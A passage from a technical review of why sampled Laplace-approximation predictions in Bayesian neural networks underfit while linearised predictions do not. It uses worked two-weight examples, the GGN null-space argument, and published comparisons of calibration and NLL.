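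Depth usually makes the true variance larger than the linearised estimate. For a chain of ten independent weights, $f=w_1w_2\cdots w_{10}$, each with mean 1 and variance 0.25, linearisation gives a variance of 2.5, the quadratic approximation gives 5.3, and the true value is 8.3. With twenty weights, linearisation gives 5 and the true value is 86.

### A network with two weights

The function $f=w_1w_2$, with one observation $y=1$, noise variance 0.01 and standard normal priors on both weights, is the smallest case that shows the whole problem. A ReLU network with one hidden unit computes this function at $x=1$ when its weights are positive. The observation constrains only the product, so the weight pairs $(1,1)$ and $(2,\tfrac12)$ fit it equally well.

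The MAP estimate minimises

$$\frac{(1-w_1w_2)^2}{0.02}+\frac{w_1^2+w_2^2}{2}$$

Setting the derivatives to zero with $w_1=w_2=a$ gives $1-a^2=0.01$. Both weights are therefore $\sqrt{0.99}\approx0.995$, and the MAP network predicts 0.99. (Two negative weights of the same size do equally well and give the same predictions.) The Jacobian is $(a,a)$, so the GGN posterior precision is

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\frac{J^\top J}{0.01}+I=\begin{pmatrix}100&99\\99&100\end{pmatrix}$$

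This matrix has eigenvalue 199 along $(1,1)$ and 1 along $(1,-1)$, so the variances are $1/199$ and 1. Moving along $(1,1)$ raises both weights and changes their product, which the observation constrains. Moving along $(1,-1)$ raises one weight and lowers the other, which to first order leaves the product unchanged, so only the prior limits the variance in that direction. The linearised prediction has mean 0.99 and variance $J\Sigma J^\top=1.98/199=0.00995$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.10.

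For the sampled prediction we also need $H$, which has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. Its curvature is $+1$ along $(1,1)$ and $-1$ along $(1,-1)$. Since $f$ is quadratic, the formulas are exact:

$$\text{mean}=0.99+\tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{199}-1\Bigr)=0.49,\qquad \text{variance}=0.00995+\tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{199^2}+1\Bigr)=0.51$$

The standard deviation is 0.71. Nearly all of the shift and the extra variance come from the direction $(1,-1)$, which the linearised prediction ignores.

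In this example we can also compute the exact posterior of the output. The likelihood depends only on the product $z=w_1w_2$, and the product of two independent standard normal variables has density $K_0(|z|)/\pi$, where $K_0$ is a modified Bessel function. Multiplying this density by the likelihood and normalising gives a posterior with mean about 0.986 and standard deviation 0.10. The linearised prediction matches this almost exactly, but the sampled prediction has half the correct mean and seven times the correct standard deviation.

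The weights that fit well lie along the curve $w_1w_2\approx1$, but the Gaussian extends along a straight line that leaves this curve. One standard deviation from the MAP estimate along $(1,-1)$, the weights are 1.70 and 0.29, and their product is 0.49. At two standard deviations, they are 2.41 and $-0.42$, with a product of $-1.01$. The linearised network outputs 0.99 at both points. About 16% of draws from the Gaussian give a negative prediction, although the only observation is 1. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) plots the corresponding curves for the ReLU version of this network.

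Repeating the observation doesn't correct the sampled prediction. With a hundred observations of $y=1$, the exact standard deviation falls to 0.01, but the sampled standard deviation stays at 0.71 and the sampled mean at 0.50. The extra data narrow the Gaussian along $(1,1)$, where it was already narrow.

### Would a more accurate covariance help?

The MAP prediction misses the target by only 0.01, but dividing by the noise variance of 0.01 gives a residual of 1, so the term that the GGN matrix drops is not negligible. Restoring it changes the precision from 199 to 198 along $(1,1)$ and from 1 to 2 along $(1,-1)$. The second change matters because only the prior constrained that direction. A close fit therefore does not guarantee that the GGN approximation is harmless.

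Sampling from the Gaussian with the exact Hessian (the full matrix of second derivatives of the loss), whose variances are $1/198$ and $1/2$, gives

$$\text{mean}=0.99+\tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac1{198}-\tfrac12\Bigr)=0.74,\qquad \text{variance}=0.01+\tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac1{198^2}+\tfrac14\Bigr)=0.135$$

The standard deviation is 0.37, which is better but still far from the exact answer, because no second-order fit to the loss captures its shape along $(1,-1)$. At distance $t$ from the MAP estimate, the negative log posterior has risen by $t^2+12.5\,t^4$. The exact Hessian reproduces the first term, the GGN matrix gives only half of it, and both miss the second. At $t=1$ the true density is about a millionth of its peak value, while the GGN Gaussian is still at 61% of its peak. In *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, Bergamin and colleagues (2023) make the same point that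 Laplace posteriors in general can put probability where the true posterior has little, and that sampled predictions usually suffer even in small models.

| Distribution over the weights | Prediction | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGN Gaussian | Linearised | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| GGN Gaussian | Sampled | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Exact-Hessian Gaussian | Linearised | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Exact-Hessian Gaussian | Sampled | 0.74 | 0.37 |
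| Diagonal GGN Gaussian | Sampled | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Exact posterior | Original network | 0.986 | 0.10 |

Surprisingly, the cruder Gaussian in the diagonal row gives much better sampled predictions. This is because keeping only the diagonal of the GGN precision gives each weight a variance of 0.01 and removes the long direction. How closely a covariance matches the curvature at the MAP estimate therefore does not reliably predict how well sampling from it will work.

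Jiménez and colleagues include second derivatives in the covariance but still predict with the linearised network. They say they don't use their own quadratic formulas for prediction because the mean would no longer equal the trained network's output and the variance would still include weights that the data do not support. On five regression datasets with gap splits, their covariance lowered the average NLL from 2.870 to 2.839 on one dataset and by about 0.001 or less on the other four. The two-weight example suggests why the gains can be so small. Its correction acts mostly along $(1,-1)$, where the Jacobian has no component, and the linearised standard deviation rises only from 0.0997 to 0.1000.

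### Why more draws do not help

A sampled prediction has two separate errors. Monte Carlo noise comes from using a finite number of draws $S$, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt S$. Bias comes from drawing out of the wrong distribution, and it doesn't depend on $S$. For the sampled mean in the two-weight example with the GGN posterior,

$$\text{mean squared error}=\underbrace{(0.49-0.986)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{0.51}{S}}_{\text{noise}}$$

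The typical error (the square root of this quantity) is 0.54 with ten draws and 0.49 with 10,000. The extra draws remove nearly all the noise, but the estimate still converges to the wrong value.

Noise can still be a problem with the ten to thirty draws common in practice. *Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Kristiadi, Eschenhagen and Hennig, 2022) considered a binary classifier whose logit has mean 5 and standard deviation 10. With 30 draws, the standard error of the estimated class probability was 0.08.

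They then compared the two errors on real data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, 10,000 draws from a Laplace posterior over the last layer gave an ECE of 10.5% and an NLL of 0.311. Ten draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, under the same prior and likelihood, gave 3.4% and 0.275. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ECEs were much closer, at 4.9% and 4.2% respectively. Since the logits are linear in the last layer's weights, the network's curvature cannot explain these gaps. The experiment supports the narrower point that error in the posterior can outweigh Monte Carlo noise.

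Kristiadi and colleagues also argue against linearisation. They fitted a Laplace posterior with the exact Hessian to all the weights of a small regression network, and found that linearised predictions differed from the average over 10,000 draws, especially in their uncertainty. They reason that sampling is the better method with so many draws, so linearisation must be inaccurate. That follows if the aim is to average the network over the given Gaussian, but not if it is to average over the true posterior. In the two-weight example, sampled and linearised predictions from the exact-Hessian Gaussian disagree in a similar way, and only the linearised prediction is close to the truth.

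How accurate linearisation is therefore depends on whether the target is the average prediction under the Gaussian or under the exact posterior. Kuang and Lin study how a given Gaussian passes through a network, and for that problem a large enough sample is correct by definition. They prove that when the input variance is small, the linearised Gaussian generally has a larger error than one with the correct mean and covariance, because it "misses the second-order mean correction". In the two-weight example, that correction is the shift from 0.99 to 0.49. Including it makes the average more accurate for the Gaussian but moves it away from the exact posterior's average.

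### How class probabilities wash out

In classification, the same shift and extra variance affect the logits. Suppose the MAP network of a binary classifier gives a logit of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98. If the logit's variance under linearisation is 4, the probit formula lowers the probability to 0.92. If sampling raises the variance to 100, treating the logit as Gaussian lowers the probability to 0.65. If the curvature also lowers the mean logit to 2, the probability is 0.58. A large enough shift can make the mean logit negative and change the predicted class, which linearisation never does with two classes.

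With more classes, the averages flatten even if every sampled network is confident. Suppose there are ten classes, and each draw gives 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others. If 30% of the draws give 91% to the true class and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, the average gives the true class 28% and each of the others 8%. The classifier is still right, but its NLL on this input is 1.27, compared with 0.09 for a single draw that gives the true class 91%. If the draws are spread evenly over all ten classes, the average gives each class 10%.

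Immer and colleagues saw this flattening on the banana dataset, a two-dimensional problem with two curved classes. The MAP network separated the classes well, but the sampled class probabilities were "completely washed out". Deeper networks did worse, as expected if products of weights cause the flattening. In their example of a two-parameter tanh classifier with a skewed posterior, a few draws can even reverse the direction of the prediction.

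An approximation that understates the spread of the logits can hide the miscalibration that inflated variance causes. On Fashion-MNIST, Kristiadi and colleagues kept the same Laplace posterior but replaced the 10,000 draws with the multi-class probit formula, and the ECE fell from 10.5% to 3.3%. They attribute the drop to two errors that offset each other: the posterior makes the logits too uncertain, and the formula generally understates that uncertainty because it ignores the covariances between logits.

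Sampled predictions can also be wrong without being close to uniform. In Miani's experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the sampled Laplace predictive had an accuracy of 14.6% and an average confidence of 58.9%. Uniform predictions over the ten classes would have had a confidence of 10%. Either the average logits had shifted towards wrong classes, or there were too few samples for their differences to average out.

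## Does the failure come from inferring with one model and predicting with another?

Immer and colleagues argue that sampling fails because it infers with one model and predicts with another. The Gaussian over the weights comes from the linearised network, but the sampled predictive passes draws from it through the original network. They therefore recommend predicting with the linearised network as well. The main competing explanation is that the Gaussian approximates the original network's posterior badly, and that linearisation hides this.

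### The argument from consistency

The GGN matrix is the exact curvature of the linearised network at the MAP estimate. One can use it to approximate the original network's curvature, but Immer and colleagues treat it as a change of model. In their view, anyone who computes a posterior with the GGN matrix has replaced the network with a generalised linear model, even if unintentionally. Immer had argued in an earlier thesis that the Gauss-Newton method simplifies the underlying model.

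Fitting a Gaussian to the linearised network's posterior is then a separate step, which could also be done with variational inference. The Laplace-GGN Gaussian is exactly this posterior when the noise is Gaussian, and approximates it in classification.

The last premise is that Bayesian prediction should average a model's predictions over that same model's posterior. The sampled predictive breaks this rule, which the GLM predictive follows. Immer and colleagues attribute underfitting to the mismatched model used for prediction and conclude that it "is not a failure of the Laplace-GGN posterior per se".

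This is a good reason to call the GLM predictive coherent, but it doesn't prove that breaking the rule must do much damage or that following it gives accurate predictions. Immer and colleagues rely on experiments for those two claims, starting with an example small enough to check in full.

### A classifier with two weights

The example has six inputs, −6, −4, −2, 2, 4 and 6, with label 0 for the negative inputs and 1 for the positive ones. The logit is $f=5\tanh(wx+b)$, with standard normal priors on $w$ and $b$. The slope $w$ controls how sharply the prediction switches between classes, and $b$ shifts the switching point. The data leave both uncertain, since the switch could happen anywhere between −2 and 2.

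Immer and colleagues use 100,000 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples as their reference. These samples show a posterior that is skewed in $w$ and has essentially no mass at negative slopes, which would reverse the predicted labels. The Laplace-GGN Gaussian instead spreads equally far above and below the MAP estimate.

Their results are plots, but the example has only two weights, so one can also solve it numerically. The MAP estimate is $w=0.41$, $b=0$, and the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.58 in $w$ and 0.83 in $b$. About 24% of its draws have a negative slope. At $w=-0.41$, the mirror image of the MAP estimate, the Gaussian's density is 36% of its peak, while the true posterior's density is about $5\times10^{-12}$ of its own peak.

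The input $x=3$ lies between two training inputs with label 1. The tanh saturates quickly, so most draws give class 1 a probability close to either 0.99 or 0.01. About 26% of the draws favour class 0, and the average probability of class 1 is 0.73, compared with 0.98 under the true posterior.

The linearised network uses the same draws and gives 0.90, with a single peak like the reference, because an extreme draw weakens its prediction without reversing it. For the draw at $w=-0.41$, $b=0$, the original network produces a logit of −4.2 and gives class 1 a probability of 0.01. The linearised network lowers the logit in proportion to the change in slope, from 4.2 to 0.7, and still gives class 1 a probability of 0.67.

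### The rival explanation: a poor posterior

The same example also supports blaming the Gaussian, which is clearly a poor approximation to the original network's posterior. A quarter of its draws have slopes that the data rule out, so the network should predict badly with them. Immer and colleagues themselves remark that the Gaussian may be "overly broad compared to the true posterior". Their claim that the posterior is not at fault is consistent with this remark only if it refers to the linearised network's posterior.

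Kristiadi and colleagues see posterior quality as the main issue. On this reading, linearisation hides errors in the Gaussian posterior that sampling exposes. The mean of the linearised prediction doesn't depend on the posterior covariance, so a good mean isn't evidence of a good posterior.

One of their examples uses a logistic regression with two weights instead of a neural network, so the logit is already linear in the weights. They measured how far each approximation to the posterior was from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions match. It was 0.040 for the Laplace approximation and 0.016 for a Gaussian fitted by variational inference. The Laplace approximation matched the posterior near its centre but put probability in regions where the true posterior had little.

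In the tanh classifier, the Laplace-GGN Gaussian has about the right width but the wrong centre. Its standard deviations for $w$ and $b$ are almost the same as the true posterior's, which are 0.57 and 0.82. Because the true posterior is skewed, its average slope is 1.04, well above the MAP value of 0.41 on which the Gaussian is centred. A Gaussian with the correct means and standard deviations puts less than 4% of its draws at negative slopes. Passing its draws through the original network gives a probability of 0.94 at $x=3$, closer to the true 0.98 than the linearised prediction of 0.90 is.

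This agrees in part with *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026), which attributes the underfitting to passing local Gaussian samples through a nonlinear network, rather than mainly to the inflexibility of the Gaussian family. For the tanh classifier, however, a better-placed Gaussian removes most of the error without changing the nonlinear network. That fix would not work for the network $f=w_1w_2$. Its good weights lie along a curve, so a Gaussian that works for sampling has to be much shorter than the true posterior.

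### Observations that separate the two

If mixing models causes the failure, the original network should predict well with a Gaussian derived from that same network. The exact Hessian gives such a Gaussian, because computing it uses neither the GGN approximation nor linearisation. If the posterior causes the failure, sampling from this Gaussian should still fail wherever it covers bad weights.

Immer and colleagues ran this test in their appendix. The exact-Hessian Gaussian also extended to negative slopes, and its sampled predictions also underfit. Solving the example numerically for all four combinations gives these probabilities of class 1 at $x=3$, where the correct value is 0.98:

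| Gaussian over the weights | Draws with negative slope | Original network | Linearised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the GGN matrix | 24% | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| From the exact Hessian | 19% | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Linearising the network helps by about the same amount with either Gaussian, and the best of the four predictions comes from the exact-Hessian Gaussian with the linearised network. Under the consistency argument, we would expect good results from the two matched pairs, which are the GGN Gaussian with the linearised network and the exact-Hessian Gaussian with the original network, and worse results from the two mismatched pairs, which include the one that did best.

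The appendix also includes a damped Gaussian like the one Ritter and colleagues used, with an artificially shrunken covariance. It was the narrowest of the three, and its sampled predictions degraded least. Putting less probability on bad weights can explain the improvement, but consistency can't, because damping doesn't make the Gaussian the posterior of either model.

A defender might reply that the exact-Hessian Gaussian fails for reasons of its own. A small change to the network $f=w_1w_2$ closes that gap. Keep the single observation $y=1$ with noise variance 0.01, but centre the unit-variance priors on 1 instead of 0. The MAP estimate is now exactly $(1,1)$ and the residual is zero, so the term that the GGN matrix drops vanishes. The exact Hessian and the GGN matrix are identical:

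$$\Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}101&100\\100&101\end{pmatrix}$$

The same Gaussian is now the Laplace approximation for both the original and the linearised network, so consistency is no reason to prefer either for prediction. Sampling still gives a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, while linearisation gives 1.00 and 0.10, close to the exact posterior. The Gaussian describes the linearised network's posterior perfectly but is a bad description of the original network's.

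Networks with uncertainty only in the last layer cannot have this mismatch, so they can show whether posterior error does harm on its own. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Kristiadi and colleagues got an NLL of 0.987 by sampling from a last-layer Laplace posterior, worse than the 0.937 of the MAP network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave 0.885. The Laplace predictions used only 20 draws, but 20 draws from a more flexible posterior, made by reshaping the Gaussian with a normalising flow, gave 0.904. Posterior error can therefore do harm without a mismatch. The harm is mild compared with the collapse in accuracy that sampling all the weights can cause, where nonlinearity turns moderate errors in the weights into large errors in the output.

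Under both explanations, the original network should do well with accurate posterior samples, and in the tanh example it does. Miani reports a similar result on a larger problem in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*. On MNIST, the original network reached 98.7% accuracy with weights produced by a random walk that adapts to the changing GGN matrix, while linearised predictions from the ordinary Gaussian reached 92.6%. So the original network predicts well when the distribution over its weights suits it. Miani describes the failure of ordinary sampling as a mismatch between the Gaussian's shape and the network's geometry.

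Much of the evidence for the mismatch explanation is equally consistent with the rival explanation, that the Gaussian covers bad combinations of weights. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (Saiapin and Batselier, 2026) studied regression models that multiply several small groups of weights together, much as a network multiplies its layers. On four real datasets, linearised predictions had a lower test NLL than sampled ones over a wide range of cut-offs for discarding directions of low curvature. The paper attributes this to the mismatch between the GGN posterior and the original model, but the rival explanation predicts the same ranking. The caption of the comparison also mentions the full Hessian, and if the Gaussian was computed from that matrix, the mismatch explanation would not apply.

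What remains of the consistency argument identifies a model for which the Gaussian is a reasonable posterior. This explains why linearised predictions can be sensible when sampled ones are not, but not why the Gaussian is such a poor posterior for the original network.

### Consistent but not necessarily accurate

A prediction can follow correctly from a wrong model. In the tanh classifier, the original network's logit can never exceed 5. With the true posterior's average slope of 1.04, the original network gives a logit of 4.85 at $x=2$, while the linearised network gives 6.76. The Gaussian is also not quite right for the linearised network. At $w=-0.41$, the linearised network's posterior density is about 6% of its peak, while the Gaussian's is 36% of its peak. Both errors affect the probability of 0.90 at $x=3$, which is better than 0.73 but still too cautious.

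Predictions can also be judged by accuracy and calibration, not only by closeness to the exact posterior. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) points out that many approximate methods, including linearised Laplace, outperform more faithful versions of the Bayesian predictive on these measures. Faithful averaging can itself make predictions too spread out. A good test score for linearisation is therefore weak evidence that it has recovered the true posterior's predictions, and a more accurate posterior need not improve the score.

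Roy and colleagues call the benefit of linearisation an open problem, and write that researchers have observed underfitting from sampled Laplace only in overparametrised models, which have more weights than observations. The sampled predictions in the tanh example underfit even though the classifier has only two weights and six observations. The data add 1.97 to the precision of $w$ and 0.46 to that of $b$, on top of 1 from the prior, so they constrain both weights, if only weakly.

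## Do weight changes that leave the training predictions alone explain the failure?

A large network usually has many directions in weight space that the training data constrain weakly or not at all. Roy and colleagues attribute the underfitting of sampled Laplace predictions to these directions. The Gaussian is widest along them, and moving the weights along them changes the original network's training predictions but not the linearised network's.

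### Different weights, same predictions

Their starting example is a ReLU network with one hidden unit:

$$f(x)=w_1\,\text{ReLU}(w_2x)$$

Doubling $w_2$ and halving $w_1$ leaves the network's function unchanged because the two changes cancel. More generally, the weights $(w_1/c,\;c\,w_2)$ compute the same function as $(w_1,w_2)$ for any $c>0$, so the weights that compute a given function form a hyperbola on which $w_1w_2$ is constant. Larger ReLU networks have one such rescaling for every hidden unit. Roy and colleagues call such a change a reparameterisation.

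They use the same word for weight changes that preserve only the training predictions. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, illustrate these changes by fitting a quadratic, which has three coefficients, to two data points. If the points are at $x=0$ and $x=1$, adding $c\,x(x-1)$ to the fitted curve leaves both fitted values unchanged but moves the prediction at $x=3$ by $6c$. Uncertainty about $c$ is therefore a good reason to distrust the prediction at $x=3$. Uncertainty about how a ReLU unit is scaled gives no reason to distrust any prediction, because the scaling doesn't affect the output at any input.

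### The null space

Stacking the Jacobians of all $N$ training inputs gives a matrix $\mathbf{J}$ with $NC$ rows and $P$ columns. Its null space is the set of directions $v$ for which $\mathbf{J}v=0$. A small step in such a direction changes no training output, to first order. Since $\mathbf{J}$ has at most $NC$ independent rows, the null space has at least $P-NC$ dimensions. For a network with a million weights and 1,000 training images in ten classes, that is at least 990,000 dimensions.

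The GGN matrix is $G=\mathbf{J}^\top\mathbf{\Lambda}\mathbf{J}$, where $\mathbf{\Lambda}$ holds the matrices $\Lambda_n$ as blocks along its diagonal. For any direction $v$,

$$v^\top G\,v=(\mathbf{J}v)^\top\mathbf{\Lambda}\,(\mathbf{J}v)$$

If $\mathbf{J}v=0$, then $Gv=0$. Conversely, if $Gv=0$, the right-hand side is zero, so $\mathbf{J}v=0$ when $\mathbf{\Lambda}$ is positive definite. This condition holds for Gaussian noise and for yes-or-no labels, so $\mathbf{J}$ and $G$ have the same null space in both cases.

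With a softmax, the null space of $G$ can be larger than that of $\mathbf{J}$. A direction that adds the same constant to every logit of an input changes the outputs, so it is outside the null space of $\mathbf{J}$. But it leaves the class probabilities unchanged, and $\Lambda_n$ gives it no curvature. The null space of $G$ still contains exactly the directions that preserve the training predictions to first order.

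### Where the Gaussian gets its width

The Laplace-GGN precision is $G+\delta I$. Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of $G$ with positive eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and let $P_0$ be the projection onto the null space. Inverting the precision gives

$$\Sigma=\sum_{\lambda_i>0}\frac{1}{\lambda_i+\delta}\,u_iu_i^\top+\frac1\delta\,P_0$$

The data narrow the Gaussian along each $u_i$. In the null space the variance is $1/\delta$, exactly as it was under the prior.

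Each draw from the Gaussian is then $\theta_{\text{MAP}}+v_0+v_1$, with $v_0$ in the null space and $v_1$ in the constrained directions. $v_0$ can be much larger than $v_1$. For a digit classifier with 44,000 weights, Roy and colleagues computed the leading eigenvalues of $G$ with 2,000 steps of an iterative method and gave every remaining direction the full prior variance, $1/\delta$. There were at least 42,000 of these remaining directions, and they accounted for more than 95% of a draw's expected squared distance from the MAP estimate.

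For the linearised network, null-space moves have no effect at a training input $x$, because $J(x)v_0=0$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,\;\theta_{\text{MAP}}+v_0+v_1)=f_{\text{lin}}(x,\;\theta_{\text{MAP}}+v_1)$$

In the original network, the weights that give the same training predictions usually lie on a curved surface, and $v_0$ points along a straight line that only touches it. To see how quickly the line leaves the surface, follow a path $\gamma(s)$ that starts at $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ in the direction $v_0$ and stays on the surface. The output at $x$ is constant along this path, so its second derivative is zero:

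$$J(x)\,\gamma''(0)+v_0^\top H\,v_0=0$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output at $x$. To second order, a straight step of size $t$ changes the output by $\tfrac12t^2\,v_0^\top Hv_0$, which equals $-\tfrac12t^2J(x)\gamma''(0)$. The error therefore comes from the curvature of the path $\gamma$. Averaging over the null-space part of the Gaussian shifts the mean at that training input by $\text{tr}(P_0H)/(2\delta)$. In the two-weight network $f=w_1w_2$, this shift accounts for nearly all of the drop in the sampled mean from 0.99 to 0.49.

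A large null space does no harm if the surface is flat, as it is for a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights.

### A distance that can be zero

Roy and colleagues develop this picture with differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces. They measure the length of a small weight change $\varepsilon$ by how much it alters the training predictions. For Gaussian noise with variance 1,

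$$\text{dist}^2(\theta,\theta+\varepsilon)=\sum_{n=1}^N\|f(x_n,\theta+\varepsilon)-f(x_n,\theta)\|^2\approx\varepsilon^\top G\,\varepsilon$$

The GGN matrix defines a metric, a rule for measuring the length of small steps in the weights. This metric is degenerate, meaning that some steps have length zero. Under smoothness assumptions, Roy and colleagues prove that two weight settings are at distance zero exactly when they are connected by a path along which the training predictions never change.

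Changing the weights without changing the training predictions is like following a contour line on a map, where walking straight ahead from a bend soon leads uphill or downhill. The Laplace approximation takes its directions from the GGN matrix at the MAP estimate and uses them however far a draw is from that estimate. In the original network the GGN matrix changes with the weights, so moving far along those directions changes the training predictions. The linearised network has the same GGN matrix everywhere and its contours are straight, so the same directions leave its training predictions unchanged at any distance.

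This is why Roy and colleagues describe linearised Laplace as only infinitesimally invariant to reparameterisation. The linearised network's flat surface matches the original network's curved one for very small changes in the weights. If training had stopped at distant but equivalent weights, the approximation would have produced a different Gaussian.

The function $f=w_1w_2$ shows how much this can matter. Take one observation $y=1$ with noise variance 0.01 and a prior precision of 1, and suppose that training stopped at one of three settings that fit perfectly. The second-order formulas are exact for this function and give the following predictions:

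| Centre of the Gaussian | Sampled mean | Sampled standard deviation | Linearised mean | Linearised standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,1)$ | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| $(2,\,\tfrac12)$ | 0.77 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| $(4,\,\tfrac14)$ | 0.94 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The null-space variance is 1 in every row. Further from $(1,1)$, sampling harms the predictions less because the hyperbola is straighter. The linearised predictions are almost identical, but only because the observation is so informative; with a noise variance of 1, their variances would be 0.67, 0.81 and 0.94. Among these settings, a Gaussian prior centred on zero favours $(1,1)$, but a network trained with a weak penalty may stop far from it.

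Roy and colleagues also make a stronger argument, that a posterior should give each function a single density, whichever weights compute it. Søren Hauberg, one of the co-authors, complained in slides for a PhD school at the Technical University of Denmark in August 2026 that the Gaussian breaks the basic rules of probability by giving one function several densities. But if the prior is Gaussian, the exact posterior also gives one function several densities. In the example above, with the prior centred on zero, $(1,1)$ and $(2,\tfrac12)$ have the same likelihood, but the second has only about a third of the first's posterior density. This breaks no rule, because these are densities over weights, and the probability of a set of functions comes from integrating over all the weights that compute them. The exact posterior predicts well because its mass stays close to the hyperbola, so good predictions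 depend on following the surface and don't require equal density along it.

### The GGN-rank experiment

If the null space causes underfitting, shrinking it should help. Roy and colleagues tested this on a network with two convolutional layers, trained on MNIST and small enough to compute the whole GGN matrix. Each training input raises the rank of this matrix by at most $C$, so building it from fewer inputs lowers the rank and enlarges the null space, while the number of weights stays fixed. They built the matrix from several subsets of the data, drew weights from each Gaussian, and found that the original network's accuracy on the training data with these weights rose as the rank increased.

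The trend fits their explanation, but it is a correlation, and the design changes both the rank of the precision matrix and the total precision. Each extra input adds a positive semi-definite term to the precision, so the variance falls or stays the same in every direction, including those that the data already constrained. We would therefore expect the same trend if the Gaussian were simply too wide. Multiplying the sum over $M$ inputs by $N/M$ could control for this, because it would keep the total precision roughly constant while the rank changed.

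There is also evidence that the width of the Gaussian matters when the rank of the GGN matrix is fixed. Raising the prior precision narrows the Gaussian without changing the rank, and it is a well-known remedy for underfitting. Roy and colleagues needed a large prior precision to get meaningful sampled predictions on CIFAR-10, and they say this is why underfitting was milder there. This is consistent with their account, because a higher prior precision narrows the Gaussian most in the null space, but it means that rank alone can't predict how badly sampling will do.

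In a smaller experiment, Roy and colleagues fitted a network with two hidden layers of ten units to a sine curve, then drew weights separately from the null-space part and the constrained part of the Gaussian. In the original network, the null-space draws alone produced high uncertainty around the training data. They found the same pattern in a small classifier for points from two Gaussian clusters. This evidence is more direct than the rank experiment because it isolates the suspected cause, but both problems are tiny and the results are plots.

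Hauberg extends the argument to network size in slides for DTU. Adding weights without adding data increases the share of directions that are reparameterisations, and Hauberg claims that Laplace fails only when these directions dominate. The "only" is too strong, because the tanh classifier has no null space and its sampled predictions still underfit.

### Where the exact argument stops

The cancellation $J(x)v_0=0$ holds at training inputs. At a new input $x^*$, the null space contributes

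$$\frac1\delta\,J(x^*)\,P_0\,J(x^*)^\top$$

to the linearised variance. This is zero if the rows of $J(x^*)$ are combinations of the rows of $\mathbf{J}$, and positive otherwise. Linearisation therefore keeps the useful part of the null-space uncertainty, such as the doubt about the quadratic at $x=3$. But the argument guarantees nothing about test accuracy or calibration. Those depend on how closely the Jacobians of the test inputs resemble combinations of the training ones. Even at training inputs, the constrained directions still contribute some variance, which Miani and colleagues bound from above and below.

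A second difficulty is that the networks in the main benchmarks may have hardly any null space in the strict sense. The full MNIST training set has 60,000 images in ten classes, so $NC$ is 600,000, far more than the classifier's 44,000 weights. For CIFAR-10, $NC$ is 500,000 and the network has about 270,000 weights. With fewer weights than training outputs, these networks aren't guaranteed a null space, though symmetries such as ReLU rescaling can still create one. The proof that equivalent weights form a smooth surface assumes both more weights than training outputs and a Jacobian of full rank.

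A looser version of the argument still holds despite this objection. If $\lambda_i$ is positive but far below $\delta$, the variance along $u_i$ is still close to $1/\delta$, so a sampled draw can move almost as far along $u_i$ as along a true null direction. Yet $u_i$ adds only $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\delta)$ to the linearised variance summed over all training outputs and weighted by $\mathbf{\Lambda}$. If 42,000 directions each had $\lambda_i=\delta/100$, they would add about 416 in total, spread over 600,000 outputs. Weakly constrained directions can therefore ruin the sampled predictions while doing little harm to the linearised ones.

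Simplified covariances cause a third difficulty. The cancellation requires the Gaussian's widest directions to be the null directions of the Jacobian. Diagonal and KFAC approximations alter the eigenvectors, and Miani and colleagues point out that draws from them will generally fall outside the null space and change the linearised training predictions. In the two-weight network, the diagonal GGN Gaussian gives a standard deviation of 0.14 whether one samples or linearises, so linearisation has no advantage. Roy and colleagues found in a toy regression that linearisation helped less with a diagonal covariance than with the full one. Miani and colleagues also note that most practical implementations of linearised Laplace use a diagonal or block-diagonal covariance. When linearisation helps in those cases, exact cancellation can't be the reason, but dropping the second-order term of the network's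 expansion could be, because that can help with any covariance.

### Compatibility with the rival explanations

The null-space account is consistent with the second-order calculation, in which damage requires both a wide posterior and a strongly curved output. Roy and colleagues identify where the posterior is widest and explain why more data of the same kind don't narrow it. The table above shows that curvature also matters, since the same null-space variance of 1 gave sampled means from 0.50 to 0.94.

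This explanation is also a more specific form of the view that the Gaussian is a poor posterior for the original network. The error is that the Gaussian extends in a straight line, whereas the surface of equivalent weights is curved. The Gaussian is not necessarily too wide in the null space, because the exact posterior can also extend a long way along that surface, where only the prior limits it. Narrowing the Gaussian improves the sampled predictions but discards genuine uncertainty about inputs unlike the training data. The explanation does not cover other posterior errors, including the misplaced centre in the tanh classifier and the errors that Kristiadi and colleagues measured in last-layer posteriors, where the surfaces are flat.

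Roy and colleagues disagree more sharply with Immer and colleagues. Both groups can explain why predicting with the linearised network works, but Immer and colleagues change the predictive model, whereas Roy and colleagues keep the original network and change the distribution over its weights, using a random walk that updates its directions as it moves.

The two explanations predict different results when a network fits its training data perfectly. The mismatch that Immer and colleagues blame disappears, but the null space and the bend in the surface remain, so Roy and colleagues' account predicts that sampling will still fail. It does fail in the version of $f=w_1w_2$ with priors centred on 1.

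## How large is the gap in direct comparisons under the Laplace approximation?

Examples with two weights show how sampling can fail, but not how much worse it makes predictions on real data. Researchers measure this by scoring sampled and linearised predictions from the same Gaussian on the same test inputs. The MAP network's score matters too, because a user can leave out the Gaussian if it doesn't improve on that score.

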